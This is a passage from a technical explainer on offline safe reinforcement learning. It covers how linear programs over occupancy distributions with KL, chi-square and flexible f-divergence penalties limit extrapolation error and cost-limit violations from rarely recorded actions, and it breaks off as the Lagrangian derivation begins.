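# Linear programming for offline safe reinforcement learning: divergence penalties and errors from unseen actions

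## Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses only recorded data to find a good way of making repeated decisions while keeping harm within a limit. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Most algorithms improve the policy by trial and error, which is harmless in a simulator but can seriously harm patients or motorists. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) cites clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as settings where people are part of the environment and accurate simulators are hard to build. These systems produce logs during normal operation, and offline methods learn from those logs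 without new experiments.

In offline safe reinforcement learning, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and "safe" means only that the policy's expected total cost stays under a stated limit.

### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, one or more costs $C(s,a)$ with a limit for each, a distribution $p_0$ of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor usually lies between 0 and 1, and a reward or cost that falls $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

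$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le C_{\text{lim}}.$$

The limit applies to the average cost, so an acceptable policy may still exceed it on a particular run. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) is stricter and requires a total cost of zero.

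In the offline version, the learner does not know $T$ and cannot try out actions. It has a fixed set of transitions produced by an earlier policy, which is often unknown. Each transition records a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. The learner faces all the difficulties of ordinary offline learning and, as *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem, must also satisfy the cost limit using only this data.

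### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

A policy is a rule for each state, but one can describe it equally well by where it spends its time. Let $P_t(s,a)$ be the chance that, at step $t$, a policy finds itself in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The policy's occupancy distribution adds up these chances, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots\big],$$

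the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Expected reward is then $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)R(s,a)$, and expected cost has the same form with $C$ in place of $R$. Because both sums are now averages per unit of discounted time, the limit has to shrink to match, and Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly replace $C_{\text{lim}}$ by $(1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}}$.

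Suppose a machine is either normal or hot, and it starts normal. In the normal state it can run slowly, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it normal, or run fast, which gives a reward of 2 and makes it hot. In the hot state it can only cool down, which gives no reward, incurs a cost of 1 and returns it to normal. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5.

| Chance of running fast when normal | d(normal, slow) | d(normal, fast) | d(hot, cool) | Expected reward | Expected cost |
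|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 0.333 |

Each reward in the table is the slow share plus twice the fast share, and each cost is the cooling share, so both are linear in the occupancies. Averaging the occupancies of the always-slow and always-fast machines gives the row for 0.4, and its reward and cost are the averages of theirs. This fails for the row for 0.5, which comes from averaging the two policies' probabilities instead. If the limit on total discounted cost is 0.4, it becomes 0.2 on the scale of the table, and the best permitted machine runs fast half the time. Linearity is the reason for taking occupancies as the unknowns, since the whole problem then becomes a linear program.

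### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward or cost of a new policy from data that other policies collected. The data distribution $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of the dataset that falls on each state-action pair. The density ratio $w(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$ measures how often the new policy visits a pair relative to how often the pair appears in the data. Averaging $w(s,a)C(s,a)$ over the dataset gives the new policy's expected cost.

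Suppose the data came from the machine that ran fast 40 per cent of the time, and an engineer wants the cost of running fast half the time. The density ratio for cooling is 0.200/0.167, or 1.2, and multiplying the recorded cost of 0.167 by it gives the right answer, 0.2. The policy ratio compares only the probabilities of an action within a state. Both policies always cool when hot, so this ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.167. That is too low because the machine gets hot more often under the new policy, which the policy ratio does not account for. Kim and colleagues found that one group of algorithms fails to respect cost limits because it produces policy ratios where the cost estimate needs density ratios.

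Reweighting can only use state-action pairs that appear in the dataset. If the recorded machine always ran slowly, the dataset contains no examples of fast running or hot states, so no choice of weights can reveal the cost of overheating. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the state-action pairs that a given policy visits.

Methods differ in how much coverage they need from the data. The oldest approach multiplies the policy ratios along an entire recorded run, and Jiang and Xie illustrate its weakness with a process that has one state and two actions. The data come from choosing actions at random, and the policy under evaluation always picks the same action. Over 20 steps, about one run in a million matches that policy throughout, and all the others receive a weight of zero. Yet even a moderate dataset has many records of each action, which is enough to evaluate the policy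 in this example. Methods that use the states require the data to cover only the state-action pairs the policy visits, not whole runs.

### How extrapolation error arises and spreads

Most offline algorithms do not work with occupancies. They descend from Q-learning, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. For each recorded transition, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

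$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The pair $(s,a)$ and the next state $s'$ come from the dataset, but the maximum is taken over every possible action $a'$, including actions that never appear in the data for $s'$. Actions that appear rarely or never in the data for a given state are called out-of-distribution (OOD) actions. A neural network still outputs a value for them. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error, which occurs when the algorithm assigns unrealistic values to state-action pairs it has not seen.

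Taking the maximum over actions biases the target upwards even when the network's errors have no upward bias themselves. If two untried actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 2 and 8, the target uses the 8.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) nearly isolates this selection effect. The experimenters trained value networks only on recorded state-action pairs, so that no unseen action entered the training targets, then found the action each network rated highest. In data from a simulated hopping robot, the recorded actions had on average 62 per cent of the greatest possible magnitude, while the top-rated actions had 95 per cent. In three other datasets, the top-rated actions reached 98 or 99 per cent. The paper attributes this to common networks extrapolating linearly beyond their data. If the estimate is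 rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising, so the highest-rated action is at the boundary of what the robot can do.

Bootstrapping, the practice of building targets out of the algorithm's own current estimates, then carries the error elsewhere. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express this as an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the total error of the estimate after round $k$ and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error made in that round. Then

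$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

Each update adds the discounted error from the next state to any new error. Discounting shrinks the inherited error slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate that the maximum keeps selecting is still half its original size at states 69 steps earlier. Kumar and colleagues mapped the errors in a small grid world where the recorded policy mostly moved away from the goal. They found that unrestricted updates spread large errors from the region with little data into the region with plenty. The value estimate for a state-action pair can therefore be poor even when the data about that pair are good.

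An agent that can still act would try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues stress that an offline agent cannot make this correction.

Their experiments suggest how serious the effect can be. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. In one test on the hopping robot, two copies learned from the same stream of data, but only one of them acted in the simulator to produce it. The other did markedly worse in every trial. A third copy, learning from a million expert transitions, drifted towards actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. A larger dataset does not necessarily help. When Kumar and colleagues gave a similar algorithm increasing amounts of expert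 data on another simulated robot, its returns stayed negative while its value estimates were large and positive.

These tests used algorithms with no offline safeguards, so they establish the mechanism but provide little evidence about methods designed to contain it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even unmodified algorithms work reasonably well on some datasets, and that data from a uniformly random policy leave no OOD actions.

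### Why a cost limit raises the stakes

An agent that seeks only reward can tolerate considerable estimation error. If two actions are worth 10 and 7 but are estimated at 13 and 10, it still chooses the better one. Lee and colleagues note that ranking actions correctly may be enough for reward, whereas a cost constraint depends on the estimated value itself. Suppose two policies have true costs of 11 and 8, estimated costs of 8 and 5, and a cost limit of 9. The estimates rank the policies correctly, but both policies appear to meet the limit, so the algorithm will choose the first if it earns more reward, even though its true cost exceeds the limit.

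The common way to enforce a cost limit is to maximise $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. An action then looks better than it is if its cost is underestimated, just as it does if its reward is overestimated, and the search for the best policy tends to select such actions. According to Lee and colleagues, actor-critic methods have the further problem that they must adjust the critic, the actor and the multiplier together, when errors from out-of-distribution (OOD) actions already make the critic and the actor unstable.

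Datasets can also contain few or no unsafe examples. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* studies datasets with only safe transitions and datasets that add at most 100 unsafe ones. A cost estimate fitted only to safe transitions is trained entirely on zero costs.

### Missing actions, rare actions and missing states

The phrase "outside the data" covers different situations that call for different treatment. In one, the dataset contains a state but no record of a particular action in that state. The action's estimated value then depends entirely on how the network generalises from other actions, and more data from the same policy will not help if that policy never takes the action there.

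Unlike an unseen action, an action with a few records has a density ratio, though it may be large. The estimate rests on real outcomes, but too few of them. If an action causes an accident one time in ten and the dataset contains five attempts, there is a 59 per cent chance that it records no accident, which would make the action look safe. More data of the same kind correct this error.

States missing from the data cause trouble mainly when the policy is run, because training updates evaluate $Q$ only at recorded states, as Levine and colleagues point out. The running agent may drift into a missing state, behave arbitrarily there and fail to get back. For the simpler task of copying correct actions, Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case result in which a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states may make on the order of $H^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $H$ steps. This falls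 to the order of $H\epsilon$ if the learner can also gather correct actions in the states it reaches itself. With 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, the number of mistakes falls from about 100 to about one.

### Two ways of staying near the data

Most methods discourage the policy from departing from the behaviour in the data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the common formulation for the expected-cost problem, which is to maximise reward while keeping expected cost under its limit and the policy within a set distance of the one that collected the data.

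COptiDICE belongs to a family of methods that work with occupancy distributions. It solves a linear program with an added f-divergence, which measures how far the new occupancies are from the data distribution, and estimates density ratios directly. Methods that estimate such ratios are called DICE methods, after "stationary distribution correction estimation."

The other family keeps the actor and the critic and makes the value estimates pessimistic. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced one such method, CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of OOD actions until they count as unsafe and trains the reward critic only on state-action pairs estimated to be safe. As the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes, CPQ encodes each candidate action with a generative model trained on the data and treats the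 action as OOD if the encoding is too far from its expected distribution. The CPQ paper acknowledges that this can also inflate the estimated costs of legitimate actions near the edge of the data.

Authors differ on how far staying near the data reduces extrapolation error. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* adds its divergence term "to avoid extrapolation error", and *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) likewise presents closeness to the data, or a penalty on unsupported actions, as the way to address it. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the error can be eliminated in a finite, deterministic process if the policy never leaves the recorded state-action pairs. A finite penalty is weaker than that restriction, because a sufficiently inflated value estimate can outweigh it. Kumar and colleagues instead found a trade-off in which a wider choice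 of policies lets in more error and a narrower one may exclude the good policies. A published criticism of the linear-programming methods also concerns whether a penalty for leaving the data removes extrapolation error or only limits it. The answer depends on what the penalty measures and on whether the program ever has to estimate the value of an unrecorded action.

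## Writing the linear program and choosing the divergence penalty

The linear program for the best permitted policy also needs conditions, again linear, to ensure that its solution is a valid occupancy distribution. The standard source for the full program is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which COptiDICE takes as its starting point.

### The linear program

The unknowns are the numbers $d(s,a)$, one for each state-action pair. With a single cost, the program is

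$$\begin{aligned}\max_{d}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)R(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)C(s,a)\le (1-\gamma)C_{\text{lim}},\\ & \sum_{a'} d(s',a')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)+(1-\gamma)p_0(s')\quad\text{for every } s',\\ & d(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } (s,a).\end{aligned}$$

The objective is the expected reward, and the inequality below it is the cost limit, both per unit of discounted time. The equations, one for each state $s'$, are the Bellman flow constraints. The left-hand side is the share of discounted time the policy spends in $s'$. The right-hand side adds the contribution from starting in $s'$ to the contribution from moving there from each state-action pair, which is discounted by $\gamma$ because the move takes one step.

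Every non-negative solution of the flow constraints is the occupancy distribution of some policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its state recovers that policy:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}.$$

If $\gamma<1$, adding the flow constraints over all states shows that the occupancies sum to one, so the program needs no separate constraint for this. In the undiscounted case, $\gamma=1$, any multiple of a solution also satisfies the flow constraints, so Lee and colleagues add the sum-to-one constraint explicitly.

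For the machine that can run slowly or fast, with $\gamma=0.5$, the flow constraints are

$$d(\text{normal, slow})+d(\text{normal, fast})=0.5+0.5\,[d(\text{normal, slow})+d(\text{hot, cool})],$$
$$d(\text{hot, cool})=0.5\,d(\text{normal, fast}).$$

They leave one number free, the fast share $y$. The slow share is then $1-1.5y$, the cooling share is $0.5y$ and the reward is $1+0.5y$. A cost limit of 0.2 caps $y$ at 0.4, where the slow share is also 0.4. The normal state's total is 0.8, so the policy runs fast half the time it is in that state, as in the earlier table.

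This policy mixes two actions only because of the cost limit. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region. With one cost limit, a corner has at most one more positive entry than there are states. So if a policy at a corner visits every state, it mixes actions in at most one of them.

Such concentration is harmless when the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are known. Offline, they are estimated, and the program puts its weight on the pairs whose estimates are most overoptimistic. Lee and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 randomly generated CMDPs with 50 states and four actions each. They estimated a model of each CMDP from between 10 and 2,000 recorded runs and solved the linear program on that model. With few recorded runs, the resulting policies severely exceeded the cost limit in the real CMDP and earned no more reward than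 the policy that had collected the data.

### Adding the penalty

The remedy is to subtract a charge for moving away from the data distribution. The constraints stay as they were, and the objective becomes

$$\max_d\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)R(s,a)-\alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D),\qquad D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)=\sum_{s,a}d^D(s,a)\,f\big(w(s,a)\big).$$

Here $w=d/d^D$ is the density ratio, $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, and $D_f$ is the f-divergence it defines. COptiDICE also requires $f$ to be strictly convex and continuously differentiable. The divergence is then zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty strength $\alpha$ converts the divergence into units of reward.

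The new objective is curved, so the program is convex but no longer linear. Any local optimum is still a global optimum, which is the main practical advantage of a linear program. Strict convexity also makes that optimum unique. Setting $\alpha=0$ restores the linear program.

In *OptiDICE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021) had already written the same program without costs. They stress that the penalty compares occupancy distributions, whereas many earlier methods compared the policies' action probabilities. When the machine runs fast half the time instead of the recorded 40 per cent, the density ratio for cooling is 1.2 but the policy ratio is 1. The occupancy penalty therefore includes a term for the extra time spent hot, whereas a penalty on action probabilities would be zero there.

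### How the divergence sets the density ratio

Solving the program involves two kinds of multiplier: a state multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each flow constraint and a cost multiplier $\lambda$ for the cost limit. They combine into a quantity that plays the part of an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the state's going rate:

$$e(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')]+R(s,a)-\nu(s)-\lambda C(s,a).$$

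For fixed multipliers, each pair becomes a small problem of its own, which is to choose the density ratio $w\ge0$ that maximises $w\,e-\alpha f(w)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(w)=e/\alpha$, and hence

$$w(s,a)=\max\!\left(0,\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\right).$$

Lee and colleagues explain in OptiDICE that $f$ determines the shape of the relation between advantage and density ratio, while $\alpha$ determines how far the solution may depart from the unpenalised one. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the condition that no action has a positive advantage becomes strict, and $\nu$ becomes the ordinary optimal value function.

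For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $f(x)=x\log x$ and the ratio is $\exp(e/\alpha-1)$. Many papers write $f(x)=x\log x-x+1$ instead, which gives $\exp(e/\alpha)$. The divergence is the same, since both distributions sum to one, and the state multipliers absorb the difference. For chi-square, $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ and the ratio is

$$w=\max\left(0,\,1+\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

With a KL penalty, the ratio grows exponentially with the advantage and never reaches zero. With a chi-square penalty, it is zero for any state-action pair whose advantage is $-\alpha$ or lower and grows linearly above that.

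COptiDICE uses the chi-square penalty for its small random problems and a mixture for simulated robots. The mixture uses the KL function for ratios below one and the chi-square function for ratios above one, so the ratio is $\exp(e/\alpha)$ when the advantage $e$ is negative and $1+e/\alpha$ when it is positive. Every recorded state-action pair therefore keeps a positive weight, and the weights do not grow exponentially with the advantage. Chi-square alone can give zero weight to every action in a state, which leaves the extracted policy undefined there.

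### Forbidden pairs and expensive pairs

Both divergences are infinite if the occupancy puts any weight on a pair that is missing from the data. If all the occupancy is on a single pair whose share of the data is $q$, the KL divergence is $\log(1/q)$ and chi-square is $\tfrac12(1/q-1)$, and both grow without bound as $q$ goes to zero.

| Share of the data, $q$ | KL divergence | Chi-square divergence |
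|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 499.5 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | about 500,000 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

At $q=0$ both divergences are infinite, even if only a tiny amount of occupancy moves there. No reward estimate, however inflated, can offset an infinite penalty, so the exact program never uses an unrecorded pair. The penalty is finite for a pair with even one record, so it discourages rare actions without excluding them. Under KL it is also small, since a tenfold drop in the pair's share of the data adds only 2.3 to the divergence.

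COptiDICE, however, assumes that $d^D$ is positive for every state-action pair. Taken literally, this rules out missing actions, and no finite dataset satisfies it when actions are continuous. Lee and colleagues' derivation of the density ratio uses the assumption only to divide by $d^D(s,a)$, which multiplies the condition for the best ratio at each pair. Where $d^D(s,a)$ is zero, the condition becomes $0=0$, which any ratio satisfies. The formula for $w$ is then unjustified at that pair, even if a neural network can supply an advantage for it.

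We can drop the assumption that every pair has data by fixing $d=0$ at each missing pair and solving over the rest, where the formula still holds. However, a solution may then not exist. A finite problem with data for every pair has a solution as long as some policy meets the cost limit. If pairs are missing, some policy must meet the limit while visiting only recorded pairs.

Suppose the machine's log contains fast running but ends before the first cooling. The flow constraints require the cooling share to be half the fast share, and the cooling share must be zero because the log contains no cooling. The fast share must then also be zero, so the program excludes fast running even though it is in the log. If the machine could also start hot, the program would have no solution.

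### A one-state example

An example with a rare action whose data are misleading shows how much the choice of penalty matters. It has one state, so the flow constraints require only that the action shares sum to one, and the cost limit is 0.3.

| | Action one | Action two | Action three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Recorded reward | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Recorded cost | 0 | 1 | 0 |
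| True reward | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| True cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The recorded figures for action three are a fluke, as the action actually earns nothing and always incurs the cost. Under the true rewards and costs, the best policy takes action one 70 per cent of the time and action two 30 per cent, for a reward of 0.44. The unpenalised program uses only the recorded figures, so it puts all the probability on action three.

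With a KL penalty and $\alpha=0.25$, each action's share before the cost limit is applied is proportional to its data share times $\exp(4R)$. The products are 2.00, 5.41 and 2.98, so the shares are 19.3, 52.0 and 28.7 per cent. The recorded cost is 0.52, which exceeds the limit. The cost multiplier therefore rises to 0.23 and cuts action two to 30 per cent. The other two actions absorb the difference in the proportion 2.00 to 2.98, which raises action three to 41.9 per cent. Enforcing the limit thus moves some weight from action two, whose cost is recorded correctly, to action three, whose cost is missing from the data, and the true cost is about 0.72.

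The chi-square penalty with the same $\alpha$ gives action three only 0.8 per cent, before and after the cost limit is applied, and the true cost is about 0.31. In the next table, the limit is applied to the recorded costs in every row except the last, which shows the best real policy.

| Penalty | $\alpha$ | Action one | Action two | Action three | True cost | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
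| None | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| KL | 0.25 | 28.1% | 30.0% | 41.9% | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| KL | 0.58 | 68.4% | 29.9% | 1.7% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| KL | 1 | 79.9% | 19.6% | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Chi-square | 0.25 | 69.2% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chi-square | 0.01 | 51.9% | 30.0% | 18.1% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Best real policy | – | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Equal values of $\alpha$ do not mean equal caution across divergences, so the two rows with $\alpha=0.25$ do not show that chi-square is fifty times as good as KL at resisting flukes. With $\alpha=1$, KL gives action three less than chi-square does at 0.25, but it also cuts the useful action two to 19.6 per cent and leaves a third of the cost allowance unused. At about 0.58, KL comes close to that chi-square result. Chi-square also fails when $\alpha$ is small enough. At 0.001 it puts everything on action three, as the unpenalised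 program does.

Even after this adjustment, the two penalties respond differently to a larger fluke. If the recorded reward for action three is 4 instead of 2, the action's share rises from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent under chi-square with $\alpha=0.25$, but from 1.7 to 35.1 per cent under KL with $\alpha=0.58$. Under KL, a value of $\alpha$ that is safe against one error may therefore be far too small for an error twice as large.

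Both penalties limit how much weight a few records can carry, whether those records are accurate or flukes. If action three really earned 2 at no cost, the best policy would take it every time, but chi-square with $\alpha=0.25$ would still give it only 0.8 per cent.

### Choosing the divergence and its strength

The divergence has to be chosen before $\alpha$, since $\alpha$ has no meaning apart from $f$. The main argument against pure KL is numerical. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the smallest value COptiDICE tries on simulated robots, an advantage of 1 gives a chi-square ratio of 101 and a KL ratio of $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. XQL, a related method, has the same kind of exponential in its training loss, and Kim and colleagues left its results at small $\alpha$ out of one comparison because of numerical instability. They note that a large $\alpha$ avoids the problem but keeps the policy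 close to the one that collected the data.

Chi-square and the mixed function both avoid the explosion, and the choice between them depends on whether it is acceptable for the program to drop recorded pairs altogether. In the three-action example they give nearly the same answer at $\alpha=0.25$, because only action three has a large ratio and both functions penalize large ratios in the same way.

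The penalty strength $\alpha$ has to suit the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. It also depends on how the divergence is defined. Kim and colleagues write chi-square as $x^2-x$ when they discuss another method, SQL. For distributions that sum to one, this is twice the value of $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, so $\alpha=0.25$ under their definition corresponds to 0.5 under the one used here. Copying $\alpha$ from one paper to another without checking the formula can therefore halve or double the penalty.

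Within one problem and one divergence, the effect of $\alpha$ is easier to predict. Kim and colleagues varied it for several methods on small random problems and averaged the results over 300 runs. Returns generally rose as the penalty grew stronger, then fell once it pulled the policy too far towards mediocre data. The methods earned similar returns when their penalty strengths were well chosen. These tests measured only reward, and the penalty strength that gives the highest reward may not keep cost under a limit.

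To choose $\alpha$ for COptiDICE on simulated robots, Lee and colleagues searched over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each task. A researcher with a simulator can run each resulting policy and keep the best, but a hospital with only its records would have to score the policies by off-policy evaluation, using the same data that may contain the flukes.

The experiments on small random problems set $\alpha=1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recorded runs, so the penalty fades as data accumulate. Under the chi-square penalty, a state-action pair with a single record among $M$ receives an occupancy of $(1+e/\alpha)/M$. If each run has about $L$ steps, then $M=NL$, and with $\alpha=1/N$ the occupancy stays close to $e/L$ however large $N$ becomes. A single chance record therefore keeps its influence as the dataset grows, whereas under a fixed $\alpha$ its influence would shrink. This hardly matters in a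 table of 200 pairs, since more runs soon give most pairs many records. The rule would be much riskier with continuous states and actions, where almost every pair has exactly one record.

A cost limit complicates the choice further, because a larger $\alpha$ is safer only if the data are safe. In the random problems, where the limit was 0.1, the results depended on the cost of the policy that collected the data. When that cost was 0.09, the penalised program without other safeguards consistently earned more reward than the policy and satisfied the limit better than the unpenalised program, though not reliably. When the cost was 0.11, the same program exceeded the limit severely. Lee and colleagues conclude that staying close to a policy that breaks the limit can harm safety. The full COptiDICE method therefore also bounds the cost estimate from above, using a KL limit separate from $\alpha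 D_f$.

### Flexible divergences for narrow or mixed data

Using a single $f$ and a single $\alpha$ applies the same divergence penalty to the whole dataset. Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, argue that this suits benchmark data better than data from practice. In practice, people often follow nearly fixed rules when collecting data because of safety and expense, so the data contain little variety, which makes values hard to estimate. Large datasets may also combine data from many people with very different levels of skill. A penalty that keeps the policy close to the behavior of all of them, including the least skilled, can be too conservative.

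The divergence formulas show how the second problem grows. Suppose one expert and one or more poor policies each contribute the same amount of data, and no two of them visit the same state-action pairs. Copying the expert exactly requires a density ratio of 2 on the expert's pairs with two contributors and 10 with ten. The chi-square divergence rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The penalty is nine times as large because a larger share of the data is poor, even though the policy and the quality of the expert's data are the same.

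Wang and colleagues also found that common summary measures of a dataset, such as the spread of its returns and how widely it explores, overlap heavily between settings in which algorithms perform very differently, so a practitioner cannot use these measures to choose the right penalty. They therefore let the penalty adjust during training.

Its flexible f-divergence joins two functions at a threshold $\beta$ on the density ratio. One function, $f_-$, applies with strength $\alpha_-$ to ratios below the threshold, and another, $f_+$, applies with strength $\alpha_+$ above it. When $\beta$ is at least 1, the combined function is

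$$f(w)=\begin{cases}\alpha_-f_-(w) & \text{if } w<\beta,\\ \alpha_+f_+(w)+kw+c & \text{if } w\ge\beta,\end{cases}$$

where $k=\alpha_-f_-'(\beta)-\alpha_+f_+'(\beta)$ makes the slopes match at the threshold and $c$ makes the values match. For a smaller $\beta$, the straight-line correction goes on the lower piece instead. The mixed function in OptiDICE and COptiDICE is the special case with KL below, chi-square above and all three parameters equal to 1.

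The paper sets the parameters by rules of thumb. The algorithm trains a second policy to imitate the data and compares the probabilities this policy gives to recorded actions with the exponentials of the estimated advantages. If $\delta$ is the cosine similarity between the two lists, then $\alpha_+=1/\delta$ and $\alpha_-=1/(1-\delta)$. The penalty on large ratios is therefore weaker when the lists are similar and stronger when they differ. The algorithm computes the threshold from the average advantage. In practice it keeps $\delta$ at 0.3 or above, so $\alpha_+$ can vary only between 1 and about 3.3, and the DICE version still multiplies the whole penalty by a fixed strength of 0.1. The method adjusts $\alpha$ within a limited range, but $\alpha$ still has to be chosen.

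The paper considers several base functions besides KL and chi-square. In the table below, $u$ stands for $e/\alpha$. The last column gives the largest divergence that a unit of occupancy can add as the pair's share of the data approaches zero.

| Divergence | $f(x)$ | Density ratio | Limiting charge per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $x\log x-x+1$ | $e^{u}$ | infinite |
| Chi-square | $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ | $\max(0,1+u)$ | infinite |
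| Reverse KL | $-\log x+x-1$ | $1/(1-u)$ for $u<1$ | 1 |
| Hellinger | $\tfrac12(\sqrt{x}-1)^2$ | $1/(1-2u)^2$ for $u<\tfrac12$ | 1/2 |
| Le Cam | $\frac{1-x}{2(x+1)}+\frac{x-1}{4}$ | $\max\!\big(0,\,2/\sqrt{1-4u}-1\big)$ for $u<\tfrac14$ | 1/4 |

Reverse KL, Hellinger and Le Cam allow mass outside the data with at most a fixed penalty, and their density ratios become infinite at a finite advantage. Used alone, they would offer little protection against a rare action with inflated recorded results. Wang and colleagues test Hellinger and Le Cam only below the threshold and keep KL or chi-square above it, so the penalty on very large ratios still grows without limit.

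The experiments used data that fit the argument. For four simulated walking and running robots and two robot-arm tasks, the experimenters trained policies to different levels of skill, made them deterministic, and mixed data from two, four or ten of them. They added four existing datasets for a simulated hand, two of which came from human demonstrations. On these 22 datasets, they compared OptiDICE with a version that used a more flexible divergence, averaging five training runs for each. The flexible version scored more than 5 points higher on 12 datasets and within 5 points of OptiDICE on the other ten. On the running robot with data from four policies, the normalised score rose from 15.9 to 47.0. In a similar comparison with IQL, which learns values from recorded actions only, the gain exceeded 5 points on four datasets.

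These results are clearer evidence for adjusting the penalty than for the particular rule. OptiDICE ran with $\alpha=0.1$ on every dataset, so some of the gain may come from a better overall penalty strength, which a search over $\alpha$ for each dataset might also have found. On the walking and running robots, both versions used the same pair of base functions, so the improvement there cannot come from a better choice of functions.

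No combination of base functions was best in every test. For the flexible version of OptiDICE on the hopping robot with four-policy data, scores ranged from 72.3 with KL on both sides of the threshold to 100.6 with Hellinger below and chi-square above. For the flexible version of IQL, KL on both sides gave the best score on the hopping robot, 80.8, but made training diverge on the walking robot. Kim and colleagues likewise list dependence on the chosen penalty as a limitation of their constrained method.

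None of the flexible-divergence tests included a cost or a cost limit, and part of the design would need to change to handle them. To connect the program with ordinary value learning, Wang and colleagues allow density ratios to be negative during training and require them to be non-negative only when extracting the policy. They acknowledge that a negative ratio has no ordinary meaning as a probability weight. Negative ratios may do little harm in a reward-only method, but under a cost limit, a negative ratio on a costly state-action pair would subtract from the estimated cost and make an unsafe policy appear to comply.

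## Solving the penalised program from samples

The learner cannot solve the penalised program directly, because the flow constraints contain the transition probabilities $T$, which it does not know. The program also has one constraint per state, and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. In OptiDICE, Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by rewriting the program so that every term is an average over recorded transitions or starting states. COptiDICE extends the derivation to cost limits, and the steps below follow that version for a single cost.

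### Turning constraints into charges

The first step moves the constraints into the objective, each with a multiplier that charges for breaking it. The result is the Lagrangian:

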